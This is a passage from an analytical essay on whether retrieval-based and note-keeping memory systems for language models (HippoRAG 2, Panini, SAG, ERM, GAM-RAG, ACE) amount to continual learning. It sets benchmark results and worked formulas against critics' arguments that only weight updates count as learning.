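| Average | 38.4 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 6.6 | 53.1 | 59.8 |

HippoRAG 2 has the best average, 2.8 points above plain retrieval. Most of that lead comes from 2Wiki, where the first HippoRAG did just as well. But the first version fell more than 10 points behind plain retrieval on both MuSiQue and HotpotQA. HippoRAG 2's main improvement is therefore that it avoids those losses while keeping the gain on 2Wiki. On NarrativeQA it leads plain retrieval by only 0.2 points, which is too little to support a claim about sense-making.

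The paper's abstract reports a larger figure, a 7% improvement on association over the best embedding model, and the final version, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, repeats it. This figure matches the gain in recall@5, the share of needed passages that appear among the first five retrieved. In the first version's tables, recall@5 averaged over MuSiQue, 2Wiki and HotpotQA rose from 80.2 to 87.1. The answers improved less, with a mean F1 gain of 3.9 points across the four multi-hop datasets. A smaller gain is plausible because the reader model can sometimes supply a missing fact from its weights, and sometimes answers wrongly even when given every needed passage. Users mostly care about the answers, so I consider the gain of about 4 points more relevant.

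Changing one part of the system at a time also showed that recall@5 on the same three datasets depends most on the entry point to the graph. Matching the question to single phrases instead of whole triples lowered recall from 87.1 to 59.6, and starting from the names in the question lowered it to 74.6. Removing the passage nodes lowered it to 81.0, while removing the language model's filter lowered it by only 0.7 points.

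They then examined 100 questions for which HippoRAG 2 had missed at least one needed passage. The filter was a common cause, as the number of questions with no starting phrase from a needed passage rose from 7 to 26 after it ran. In half of the cases, the graph search failed even though at least half of the starting phrases were right. Extraction was rarely the cause, since the graph lacked a nearby phrase from the needed passages in only 2 cases. So the links mostly exist, but the system doesn't always follow the right ones.

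### Does structure usually help?

RAPTOR, GraphRAG, LightRAG and the first HippoRAG all averaged below plain retrieval in that table. LightRAG's average of 6.6 is far below the 38.4 that the reader scored with no retrieval, which suggests that the method suits the test poorly rather than that organising a store tends to damage it. GraphRAG also seems a poor fit, because its designers wanted to answer questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are.

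Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SAG*, repeated the comparison on MuSiQue, 2Wiki and HotpotQA with a newer reader, Qwen3.6-Flash, and got a different result. All the structured systems used the same embedding model, BGE-Large. The average F1 was 59.7 for plain retrieval with that model, 61.8 for LightRAG, 66.4 for HippoRAG 2 and 67.5 for GraphRAG. So the earlier failures of GraphRAG and LightRAG were probably due largely to the reader and the set-up.

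In the same experiment, plain retrieval with NV-Embed-v2, a stronger embedding model, also averaged 66.4. Switching to a better encoder therefore improved the average as much as adding HippoRAG 2's graph to the weaker one. The two improvements can add up, though. In the original tests, HippoRAG 2 raised recall@5 on MuSiQue by about 5 points with each of three embedding models.

### Panini: storing questions and answers

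In Panini, a system that Rajesh and colleagues released in February 2026, a language model reads each document once and writes a network of short questions and answers about it. The reader is not given any passages. From a sentence on Barack Obama's birth, the model would write "When was Barack Obama born?" with the answer "August 4, 1961", a similar pair for his birthplace, Honolulu, and reversed pairs such as "Who was born on August 4, 1961?" Each pair connects an event to a person, place or date, and the network also records roles, such as Obama's as the 44th president.

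A language model first splits the user's question into simpler ones. For example, "When did Lothair II's mother die?" becomes "Who was Lothair II's mother?" and "When did that person die?" For each question, the system searches the stored pairs by keyword and by embedding. A reranker, a model that reads a question and a candidate together, scores how well they match. The system then uses the answer to one question to complete the next.

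An early mistake would spoil everything after it, so the system follows up to five chains of answers at once. It ranks them by the geometric mean of their scores:

chain score = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_t)^(1/t)

where s₁ to s_t are the reranker's scores for the t steps so far. The search for Lothair II also turns up Lothair I, whose mother had the same first name, and this produces two chains.

| Candidate for the mother | Step 1 | Step 2 | Chain score |
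| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ermengarde of Tours | 0.92 | 0.94 | √(0.92 × 0.94) = 0.93 |
| Ermengarde of Hesbaye | 0.78 | 0.93 | √(0.78 × 0.93) = 0.85 |

The chain through Ermengarde of Tours scores highest and gives the right answer, 20 March 851. The scores for the second steps alone, 0.94 and 0.93, would barely have separated the candidates. A weak link also lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. For example, a chain with scores of 0.99 and 0.30 has a geometric mean of 0.54 but an ordinary average of about 0.65.

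Rajesh and colleagues set three criteria for a continual learner, the first of which is reasoning over its store. On this criterion, Panini averaged an F1 of 56.1 over six datasets, compared with 53.3 for HippoRAG 2 and 50.6 for plain retrieval with NV-Embed-v2. This average counts each dataset equally and uses GPT-4o-mini as the reader model, so it isn't comparable with the averages above. Panini also gave the reader model fewer tokens per question, 320 compared with 705 for plain retrieval.

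Panini's gain over HippoRAG 2 is largest on NQ, at 7.4 points, and NQ questions need only one passage. On the four multi-hop datasets it averages 1.8 points, so the gain is not mainly in association. Panini also had the advantage of using GPT-4o to split questions into steps and a commercial reranker to score the candidates, while the HippoRAG 2 figures come from a system whose only language model was GPT-4o-mini. When Rajesh and colleagues replaced Panini's planner and reader with small open models, it still led on MuSiQue, by 52.4 to 45.4. However, they had trained the new planner on examples from MuSiQue's training set, so this is not a fair comparison either.

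A better test of the store itself keeps the searcher the same and changes only what it searches. Rajesh and colleagues did this with Search-R1, an agent trained to search repeatedly, and on average it gained very little from the structured store. In the figures from their ICML talk, it averaged 49.0 when it searched ordinary passages by embedding and 49.4 when it used Panini's pairs and search method. The gain was larger on 2Wiki, at 3 points.

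### Declining to answer

A system should say so when its store lacks the answer. To test this, Rajesh and colleagues had a group of language model agents answer MuSiQue and 2Wiki questions from the source documents, then checked the results by hand. They found 247 questions that couldn't be answered from the documents, because evidence was missing, the question was ambiguous or the dataset contained an error. About one in six of the MuSiQue questions were in this group, so even a perfect system could not honestly get full marks on that dataset.

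Each system had instructions to answer from the evidence or reply "N/A". The talk gives these averages over the two datasets:

| | F1 on answerable questions | Correct refusals (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 36.8 | 78.7 |
| Embedding retrieval with reranker | 62.5 | 66.6 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 74.6 | 58.6 |
| Panini | 79.8 | 74.0 |

With BM25, the reader does well at declining unanswerable questions, but this is because BM25 often fails to find the evidence, so the reader also declines many questions that it should have answered. HippoRAG 2 finds more of the right passages, but it also supplies related passages when a question has no answer, and the reader uses them to produce an answer anyway. Panini does well on both answerable and unanswerable questions, perhaps because a few short answers offer less material for a wrong guess than five full passages.

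Even so, Panini answered about a quarter of the questions it should have refused. Its advantage also depends on the reader model. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, Panini refused correctly 61.3% of the time, compared with 70.6% for plain embedding retrieval, although it was still far better on answerable questions.

### When the combining happens

The system that Rajesh and colleagues tested does less linking in advance than their comparison with human memory suggests. It resolves names only within a single document and stores no connections between documents. If one document names Lothair II's mother and another gives the date of her death, the chain search has to connect them each time someone asks when his mother died. Rajesh and colleagues list saving frequently used connections as future work.

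HippoRAG 2 links documents in advance, but it draws no conclusions from the links. *Realize What Matters* (2026) criticizes it for adding information from each passage to the shared graph without gaining a broader understanding with which to reinterpret earlier passages. Suppose a maintenance assistant reads a new bulletin stating that all F-19 filters are unsafe above a certain pressure. The graph connects the bulletin to the pump's manual through the phrase "F-19", but nothing in the store records that the pump may now be dangerous.

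*IndexRAG* (2026) moves the reasoning from query time to indexing time. It looks for connections between documents and stores them in a form that an ordinary vector search can find. In the earlier example, where the press takes the same filter as the pump, such a store could hold a new entry stating that the press takes an F-19. This is much closer to the fourth premise.

But a system can also do well without stored links. SAG, which Wu and colleagues built at Zleap AI, saves a short statement of each passage's content with a list of the names and topics in it. When a question arrives, SAG finds some promising passages and looks up others that share a name with them. A language model then reads up to 100 candidates together and picks those that jointly support an answer. On MuSiQue, SAG's recall@5 was 80.4, compared with 65.1 for HippoRAG 2 with the same embedding model.

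That final choice accounts for most of the lead. With a reranker that scored candidates separately, SAG's recall fell to 67.1. Recall also dropped by 11 points when SAG didn't look up passages by shared names. Because of its simple design, SAG treats "Apple" and "Apple Inc." as different things, a problem that HippoRAG 2's synonym links can reduce.

When a system combines its entries matters for the claim that it learns, but makes little difference to someone who only wants correct answers. A system that rediscovers the same connection for every question is never better prepared for the next one, no matter how often it has combined its entries.

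### Collections that grow

The main results above all come from fixed collections, where the system indexes every passage before it answers any questions. *IndexRAG* describes its own setting this way. Such tests can show that a system connects passages, but they don't show that it can connect new passages with ones stored long before, as a continual learner must, because the whole collection arrives at once.

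Some experiments do let the collection grow. When Rajesh and colleagues expanded the store for 200 MuSiQue questions from about 4,000 passages to about 12,000, Panini's accuracy fell less than that of keyword or embedding search. Wu and colleagues started with a quarter of each collection and added the rest in stages. On MuSiQue, recall@5 fell from 69.2 to 60.3 for HippoRAG 2 and from 87.9 to 82.6 for SAG. On NQ, where one passage is enough, SAG lost only 2 points. Wu and colleagues attribute the larger losses on MuSiQue to new passages that mention the same names and push out the passage that connects two facts.

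*SAG2* (2026), which replaces embeddings with keyword search and a model that judges candidates, tested much further growth, from 21,614 documents to 511,959. Its lead over BM25 in recall@5 stayed between 13.0 and 15.5 points.

In all of these experiments, the added material is irrelevant to the test questions. The experiments therefore measure how well a system resists dilution, which bears on the third premise, that new entries leave old ones usable. They provide little evidence about the fourth premise, because no question requires the system to use anything new.

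*RAG Meets Temporal Graphs* (2025) has a more suitable design. Its store starts with 384 documents from 2020 to 2023, then adds 96 from 2024. The test repeats the old questions after the update to check that the system still answers them. A second set of questions needs facts from the whole period, 2020 to 2024, so a system may have to connect a new document with an old one. However, the test includes only one update, and a store in daily use would go through thousands.

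## Stores that change with use

In most of the growth experiments above, the store only received documents, and how well the system answered one question did not affect how it handled the next. Some newer systems revise the store after a success or a failure. The case that these systems learn is stronger, because practice can improve them even when no new documents arrive. Two copies with the same documents but different question histories would perform differently.

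Suppose a mechanic asks the maintenance assistant why the press is "wheezing". The manual calls this fault a drop in inlet pressure, so the first search fails and the assistant has to try other wordings. With a plain store, it would have to repeat this process if someone asked the same question next month. A store that changes with use could record that the page on inlet pressure answered a question about wheezing, or keep a note on how to diagnose the fault.

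### Moving the search keys

A common remedy for such mismatches is query expansion. A language model adds related terms to the question, or writes an imaginary answer and searches for text that resembles it. This is slow, and the system discards the expansion afterwards. *RAG without Forgetting* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Evolving Retrieval Memory (ERM), that keeps the parts of the expansions that worked. ERM changes only the keys, the representations that the search compares with the question, and leaves the documents and all model weights unchanged. In an embedding system, a document's key is its embedding.

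1. The system searches with the expanded question. It continues only if a check finds that the search returned the right documents or that the final answer was good.
2. For each retrieved document i and each piece j of the expansion, it calculates how much the piece would have helped the original question if it had been part of the document's key:

 gain = sim(q, k_i + e_j) − sim(q, k_i)

Here q, k_i and e_j are the embeddings of the question, the document's key and the piece. The system drops any piece whose gain is not positive. It then adds up each piece's gains over many questions, giving more weight to the pieces that helped a question most. After a batch of questions, it adds the x pieces with the highest totals to the document's key.

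A search for "wheezing" can then find the page on inlet pressure without expanding the query. In Dietterich's terms, this is closer to sorting the phone book than to adding a page.

Hu and colleagues prove that the keys eventually settle, though not necessarily at good values. The proof assumes that no piece's embedding is longer than some bound M, so one update can move a key by at most x × M. This limit alone would not stop a key from drifting forever. A finite set of questions produces finitely many updates, so the result is almost automatic. For an endless stream of questions, the theorem also assumes that the total movement is finite, which is very nearly the conclusion. The method relies on a stopping rule, which reacts when the gains tail off, to satisfy this assumption.

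In the second step, if sim is the dot product, k_i cancels out and the gain is q · e_j, which is the same for every retrieved document. A distractor retrieved in a successful search would then get as much credit as the page that answered the question. With cosine similarity the gain can differ between documents, but the check in the first step still applies to the search as a whole. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may reinforce early biases in retrieval.

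They tested it on 13 datasets, using between 30% and 80% of the questions for practice and the rest for testing, with the keys frozen. The scores below measure the relevance of the top-ranked document from 0 to 100. Pony contains questions about the Pony programming language, and Robotics comes from an online forum.

| Retriever | Average of 13 datasets | Pony | Robotics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
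| BM25 | 26.3 → 38.5 | 36.6 → 60.0 | 22.8 → 24.1 |
| BGE-Large | 48.6 → 55.7 | 43.1 → 87.5 | 43.4 → 40.4 |
| Voyage | 50.8 → 56.3 | 41.0 → 81.2 | 42.9 → 41.5 |

The embedding retrievers gained most on the coding and mathematics datasets and little on the forums, where some scores fell. Pony suits the method well because it has only 7,894 documents and an average of 22 relevant ones per question, so practice and test questions must often share relevant documents. On five of the forum datasets, no two questions share a relevant document. BM25 still improved there by 6% to 47%, which is hard to explain, since the documents needed for the test questions were not relevant to any practice question. Hu and colleagues suggest that untouched documents rise in the ranking as the keys of others become more specialised.

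Answers improved less than rankings did. On the seven forum datasets, the average answer score rose from 72.6 to 76.6 with BM25 and from 77.4 to 79.0 with GTE-Base, an embedding model. The same language model wrote and graded the answers. The gain in speed is clearer. A search took 0.15 to 0.28 seconds, compared with 7 to 15 seconds for a method that expands every question.

### Updating by uncertainty

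A store that changes a lot after every result will pick up flukes, but it will learn slowly if it hardly changes. *GAM-RAG* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a solution from the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track a moving object from noisy readings. The filter gives more weight to a new reading when its current estimate is uncertain.

GAM-RAG links names to the sentences that mention them, and sentences to their passages. Each sentence has a memory vector m, which starts as the sentence's embedding, and an uncertainty π, which starts at 1. (A second pair handles dates.) After the system answers a question, a language model judges which of the selected sentences supported the answer. A supporting sentence gets y = 1 and any other gets y = 0. The system then makes four calculations, with q as the question's embedding, scaled to length 1:

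error = y − cos(q, m)

gain K = π / (π + R)

new m = m + K × error × q

new π = (1 − K) × π + Q

R is the judge's unreliability. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.5 for a favourable verdict and 1.0 for an unfavourable one, because a sentence that looks useless may still be a link in a chain of facts. Q is a small constant that keeps the uncertainty above zero.

In a two-dimensional example, let q be (1, 0) and m be (0.6, 0.8), so that their cosine is 0.6. The judge says that the sentence helped. The error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the gain is 1 / 1.5 = 0.67, so the new memory is (0.6 + 0.67 × 0.4, 0.8) = (0.87, 0.8). Scaled back to length 1, this is (0.73, 0.68), and the cosine has risen to 0.73. If the same question comes up twice more with the same verdict, and Q is small enough to ignore, the updates are:

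| Update | Uncertainty before | Gain | Cosine before | Cosine after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The steps shrink as evidence builds up, but this only partly protects against a wrong verdict. An unfavourable third verdict would have lowered the cosine from 0.78 to 0.72, more than the second update had raised it.

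At the next search, the system multiplies the sentence's ordinary similarity to the question by

1 + (1 − π) × cos(q, m)

This factor is 1 at the start, when π is 1, so an untested memory has no influence. After the three favourable updates, the factor is about 1.69.

Wang and colleagues report gains on five datasets, but most of the gains come from rerunning the same questions, so they measure practice on the test itself. The judge never sees the correct answers. A more informative experiment on 2Wiki, the multi-hop dataset, compares three kinds of test question after five rounds of practice. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged correct.

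| Test questions | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same as in practice | 65.3 → 71.8 | 7.4 → 3.1 |
| Reworded | 64.6 → 71.0 | 7.8 → 3.3 |
| Different, but of the same type | 62.9 → 69.8 | 11.0 → 3.6 |

The last row is the best evidence so far that a store can produce forward transfer with every model's weights fixed. It is a little puzzling that the new questions gained as much as the repeated ones, because a memory attached to one sentence should help mainly with questions that need that sentence. Some of the new questions may rely on the same sentences as the repeated ones, since both halves of the test draw on one collection.

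### Written lessons and context collapse

Both of these methods improve the search. Other systems write down what they have learned about doing a task, like the mechanic who noted that the seals should be checked before the motor. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call their version ACE and its collection of notes a playbook. It divides the work among three roles, all played by the same language model in the main tests:

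1. The Generator attempts a task and marks which notes helped or misled it.
2. The Reflector studies the attempt and extracts lessons from it.
3. The Curator turns the lessons into a few short entries.

Ordinary code, rather than a language model, then merges the entries into the playbook. Each entry has an identifier, content such as a strategy or a common mistake, and two counters for how often it proved helpful or harmful. New entries go at the end. The system compares embeddings to find near-duplicates and removes them, either after every update or only when the playbook becomes too long for the prompt.

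ACE makes small edits to its notes to avoid a failure seen in an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, which had a language model rewrite all of its notes at every step. Qizheng Zhang and colleagues ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and office apps. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored without notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. This is a single case, but they also tested ACE without small edits. That version completed 67.3% of the standard AppWorld tasks, compared with 76.2% for the full version, so most of ACE's gain over the 63.7% baseline depended on the small edits.

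ACE also needs a reliable sign of success. In AppWorld, the agent can see whether its code ran, but it gets no such signal in FiNER, where the task is to label terms in financial reports. When ACE learned during the FiNER test and received the correct labels after each item, its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7%. Without the labels, accuracy fell from the same 70.7% baseline to 67.3%.

Small edits reduce the damage from revision but do not remove it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026; a different Zhang) tested seven note-keeping systems, including ACE, in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, and each declined from its peak in at least one setting. They then varied what GPT-5.4 could do to its notes while it worked through a long series of visual puzzles with the solutions supplied.

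| What the model could do | Accuracy on new puzzles of the same kinds (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Rewrite existing notes (the default) | 43.2 |
| Only add notes, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0 |
| Only add notes, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Write no notes and keep the raw records | 76.6 |

Rewriting did a lot of harm, and so did letting the model see its earlier notes while writing new ones, presumably because it built on their mistakes. ACE's additions and removals are most like the third row. The uncompressed records in the last row worked best, which is some evidence against the view that learning requires compressing experience.

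The decline also occurred with a more capable model. GPT-5.5, running in a coding agent with full control over its notes, solved 78% of the puzzles with no notes, 80% at its peak and 68% after 400 steps. By contrast, *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports gains on 86 tasks withheld from the model that revised the memory. The agent completed 54% of them with its starting memory and more with every revised memory, and a second round of revision improved on the first. Two rounds may be too few for the decline to begin.

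### Skills or advice?

A written lesson has no effect until a model reads it, and even then the model may ignore it. For this reason, *Metis* (2026) describes text memories as advice and contrasts them with stored code that an agent can run as a tool. A tool turns a procedure of many steps into one action. But any error in the code recurs on every call, whereas bad advice may do no harm if the model ignores it.

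*Metis* compares code memory with text memory using the same set of past attempts. The agent either met tasks that had already contributed to its memory or could use only what it had learned from earlier tasks. Accuracy was 22.3 points lower in the second condition with code memory, but only 5.6 points lower with text memory. So most of code's advantage on familiar tasks did not carry over to new ones.

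The system built on this result first writes plans as text. Once the agent has selected a plan for enough tasks, a model turns it into tools, each of which must serve at least two differently structured requests. On AppWorld's development tasks, the agent scored 56.1% with no memory, 60.2% with code alone, 62.3% with text alone and 66.7% with both. It scored 63.2% when plans were converted to code after every task rather than after repeated use.

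A store of tested tools seems to hold skills, because the system can now do in one step what it previously had to work out. Text notes are harder to classify. Some do become more general with use. In *Use and Disuse* (2026), a note from a simulated household began as one concrete operation with a desk lamp. Later tasks confirmed it with other kinds of object, and eventually the note no longer listed the objects. But the model still has to read and apply the note each time, which a weaker model might not manage, so part of the skill is in the model. A rule that helps with one kind of task may also do harm in another, so *RIZZ* (2026) keeps separate playbooks for different kinds of task.

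### The missing theory

Gradient descent trains a model's weights by taking small steps in the direction that reduces the loss, and mathematicians have worked out conditions under which it converges. When the store is text, a language model usually revises its own notes. Qingyao Ai (2026) writes in *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* that this often works, but that current accounts offer only "limited guidance" on when repeated revision improves performance or whether it converges. They also don't show how to tell a useful update from a rephrasing. Ai calls this a substantial theoretical gap.

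The proofs for ERM and GAM-RAG do not fill this gap. They show that vectors settle or move towards the judge's verdict, but not that answers get better. They also concern vectors, which a system can move by a chosen distance, and text has no obvious equivalent of a small step. For example, deleting the word "not" from a maintenance note reverses the instruction.

Ai asks whether revision could be guaranteed never to make things worse, given some assumption about feedback quality. The FiNER result suggests that any such guarantee would need a fairly strong assumption. Ai also conjectures that condensing experience into general rules should work better than keeping verbatim records when tasks are repetitive, and worse when tasks vary. Researchers can test this now, and the puzzle experiments give it mixed support. When Dylan Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave a model puzzles from a single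 family, its notes kept working on exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

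## The objection that retrieval is not learning

Systems such as ACE and GAM-RAG improve with practice while their models' weights stay fixed. Critics reply that only the files have improved. They argue that a store does not have to compress what it takes in, that it gives the model no rules for handling new cases, and that it cannot hold knowledge nobody can put into words.

### The filing cabinet

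Aubakirova and Bornstein (2026), in *Why We Need Continual Learning*, imagine the world's biggest filing cabinet, with every fact perfectly indexed and instantly available. They argue that the cabinet has not learned anything, because it has never had to compress what it holds. Both authors are investors at the venture capital firm a16z. Their article also surveys start-ups in the field, including some that sell retrieval and others that work on updating weights.

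The argument draws on Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has described language models as compression algorithms. It has four premises:

1. Training squeezes a huge body of text into a much smaller set of weights.
2. The weights can't hold everything, so the model has to find patterns, and patterns also apply to new cases.
3. A store can keep everything it receives, so it never has to find patterns.
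4. Learning consists of finding such patterns.

The third premise fits a plain store of passages, but structured stores compress what is written to them. Panini turns documents into short questions and answers, and ACE turns whole attempts at a task into notes of a few lines. Aubakirova and Bornstein accept that most agent software compresses its records in some way. They answer that models should learn to do the compressing themselves, because methods that learn have tended to beat hand-built ones in AI. They may be right, but a prediction about which kind of compression will work better gives no reason to say that a store which compresses hasn't learned.

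Compression also does not always help. In the puzzle experiments described earlier, a model did better with its raw records than with any version of its own notes.

The cabinet also has no reader, whereas a RAG system has a language model that has already found many patterns in text. Suppose the maintenance assistant's store holds ten raw repair reports, each about a pump that lost pressure because of a worn seal, and nobody has written down a general rule. A model that reads all ten together can still suggest checking the seal when an eleventh pump loses pressure. It finds the pattern when the question arrives instead of when the reports come in.

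The system has to repeat this work for the next pump, though. And if the pattern were visible only across 10,000 reports, the reader would never see enough of them at once. Training on all the reports might reveal it.

Aubakirova and Bornstein suggest that chatbot memory features often make people uneasy because people want competence, not recall. An assistant that shows someone their old reply to a similar email is less useful than one that can anticipate how they would answer a new one. The two writers offer no evidence for their explanation of the unease, and recall and competence are less distinct than they look, since a good reader given a dozen old replies can often imitate the writer's approach.

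### Does discovery need new weights?

One of Aubakirova and Bornstein's claims is easier to test. They see a strong argument that models will have to update their weights after release to solve problems that require real discovery, such as new mathematics. Their example, which they credit to the researcher Yu Sun, is Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians failed to prove it for over 350 years, but not for lack of access to the literature. Andrew Wiles spent seven years on it and had to invent new techniques to connect two distant branches of mathematics. In April 2026, Aubakirova and Bornstein called the question of whether models need such updates empirical and unanswered.

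AI has produced a lot of new mathematics since then, but we can use it as evidence only if we know whether the model's weights changed during the work.

In the best-known case, the model's weights did change during the work. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents proved, in about 88 hours, that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. Their model had been in training since August 28, four days before the effort began, and when a further-trained version became available partway through, OpenAI moved the agents to it. In the announcement, OpenAI does not say whether the extra training used any of the agents' own results.

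In OpenAI's account, the agents' findings were shared as text. Nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI put that solution into the prompts of others. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The agents working on Navier–Stokes also sent 2.7 million messages. This looks more like a shared store than weight updates, but the new weights may also have helped, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much.

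Some knowledge may also have entered the weights from outside. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year using Claude and Codex. In the blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying he asked whether the model had been trained on their Codex sessions and got no answer. OpenAI wrote that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's unpublished work. It said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

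The 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026 are better evidence. Almost all came from a single agent working from a single prompt, according to a company statement reported in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the number of attempted problems at about 4,000. Of the 372 results, 63% solve the problem in full and another 27% settle special cases. Leech and colleagues judge at least three to be at the level of a Fields Medal.

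One agent with one prompt and a few hours has little opportunity to train on the problem it is solving. OpenAI does not state that the weights stayed fixed, and it could have trained the model further between problems. But the model most likely found most of these proofs with the weights it had at the start. If so, new mathematics does not always require weight updates after release. Harder problems could still require them, since the model made no reported progress on about nine in ten of the problems it tried.

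*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of computer-checked code. The result doesn't help either side, because we can't tell what it implies about fixed weights without knowing whether Anthropic updated the model during that work.

The October results support the narrower reply that a model with fixed weights can go well beyond the text it has seen. None of this shows that a model can learn through a growing store, because an agent that works from a single prompt has no store that builds up from one problem to the next, and its ability comes from earlier training.

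### Generalising to new combinations

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, make the case in mathematical terms. They think retrieval is the right choice for current products, partly because people can inspect and delete the entries, but they object to saying the model has learned when only its notes have improved.

Xu and colleagues compare a model with a growing external store to a physics student with a textbook. In a classic psychology experiment, novices grouped physics problems by surface features, such as whether they involved an inclined plane, while experts grouped them by principle, such as conservation of energy. Xu and colleagues argue that an agent with a growing store remains a "frozen novice" because its weights at session t, θ_t, equal its initial weights, θ_0, however many notes it has. This is true by definition of any system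 with fixed weights. Their Theorem 1 addresses the separate question of whether fixed weights make the system worse at anything.

Suppose a field has k basic concepts, such as drugs, and a rule ⊕ that gives the right output for any two of them, such as how they interact. The number of pairs is

N = k(k − 1) / 2

Two systems receive the same n worked examples, each giving one pair and its correct output. A retrieval system stores the examples and gives the K most relevant ones to a frozen model, while the other system trains its weights on them. Both are then tested on all N pairs.

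The theorem rests on an assumption about the frozen model. On pairs that are not in the store, its accuracy never exceeds some limit ᾱ, which is below 1, whichever K examples it sees. Let δ be the error rate that the user will accept, and suppose that ᾱ is below the target accuracy of 1 − δ. Then the retrieval system needs at least

n_R = (1 − δ − ᾱ) / (1 − ᾱ) × N

stored examples. A suitable learner that updates its weights can reach the target with probability 1 − β from a number of examples that is, up to a constant factor,

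n_P = [d × log(1/δ) + log(1/β)] / δ

where d measures the complexity of the family of rules that the learner chooses from. N grows with the square of k. If d stays the same as concepts are added, the ratio of n_R to n_P also grows with the square of k, and if d grows in proportion to k, so does the ratio.

The proof for the retrieval system is short. It gets every stored pair right, which is a generous assumption, and at most a share ᾱ of the others. Its overall accuracy is therefore at most

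n/N + (1 − n/N) × ᾱ

Requiring this to be at least 1 − δ and solving for n gives n_R. The bound for the trained system is a standard result in learning theory. When the correct rule belongs to a limited family, a modest number of random examples is enough to rule out the candidates that are often wrong.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with arithmetic. The concepts are numbers, and the rule is

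a ⊕ b = (a × b + c) mod p

where mod p means the remainder after division by a prime p, and c is an unknown constant. Take 20 numbers, so that there are 190 pairs, and let p be 101 and c be 7. One worked example is that 5 and 9 give 52. A learner that knows the form of the rule can see that 45 + c = 52, so c is 7. It can then handle any other pair. For 12 and 15 it gets 180 + 7 = 187, which leaves a remainder of 86. A single example was enough.

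Suppose the frozen model gets 30% of new pairs right and the user wants 90% overall. The retrieval system needs (0.9 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) × 190, or 163 stored examples. With 40 numbers there are 780 pairs, so the retrieval system needs 669 stored examples, while the learner still needs one.

How large the gap is depends on ᾱ. These are the figures for 20 numbers and a target of 90%:

| Frozen model's accuracy on new pairs | Stored examples needed, out of 190 |
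| --- | --- |
| 0% | 171 |
| 30% | 163 |
| 60% | 143 |
| 80% | 95 |
| 85% | 64 |
| 90% or more | 0 |

So the theorem counts against retrieval only if the frozen model can't combine retrieved concepts reliably enough. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the separation vanishes when the model composes well. They expect the assumption to hold where the rule was rare or missing in the model's original training, as with new clinical protocols, a company's legal conventions or specialised engineering standards.

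But a model can often apply a rule it has never seen before if it can read the rule. In the arithmetic example, the learner already knew the form of the rule and only had to find c. If the store contained a sentence stating that form, a frozen model that can run code could also work out c from one retrieved example, and its accuracy on new pairs would be close to 100%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a retrieved rule can generalise perfectly, and that prompting a model to break a problem into simpler steps can raise ᾱ a lot.

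At the other extreme, the outputs may follow no pattern. A frozen model can then only guess at new pairs, but a trained model has no pattern to learn either. The family of possible rules is so large that d equals N, so the trained system also needs to see most of the pairs.

The objection therefore applies to cases in between, where training can extract a rule from the examples but the model can't work it out from the few that fit in its prompt. There are probably many such cases, including rules that show up only across thousands of noisy examples. Xu and colleagues look for general conditions that would guarantee this gap, but their argument requires the candidate rules to disagree on a substantial share of pairs. When the rules disagree less often, researchers have to measure ᾱ instead.

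The theorem's assumptions also favor the trained system. It assumes a learner suited to the family of rules, but the proof does not show that further training turns a language model into one. It also leaves out forgetting, which can be substantial. Xu and colleagues have not compared the two approaches on a frontier model with equal computing budgets, but they describe how to do it. In their proposed test, an agent would meet concepts only one at a time over many sessions, then face questions that combine them. They would compare stored episodes, stored summaries of rules, weight training and a hybrid, all with the same base model. If a system with fixed weights consistently matched one that updates them, they would give up their claim about performance in that field.

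Critics who say retrieval is not learning would still maintain that a model with an external store differs from one with updated weights in what persists. For this reason they also want to test the agent without its notes. This is a good test of whether the model has learned, but an odd test of the whole system, because the notes are part of it.

GAM-RAG, which adjusts its memory vectors after each verdict, is also a borderline case in their classification. They count a retrieval policy that changes with experience as a form of learning, even if the model that writes the answers stays frozen, and by that standard GAM-RAG seems to learn a little.

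### Knowledge that nobody can put into words

Aubakirova and Bornstein also argue that a prompt can convey only what language can express, and that language can't express some patterns, such as the texture that distinguishes a tumour from a harmless mark on a medical scan, or the rhythm of a particular person's speech. They conclude that only weights can hold a pattern that no description captures.

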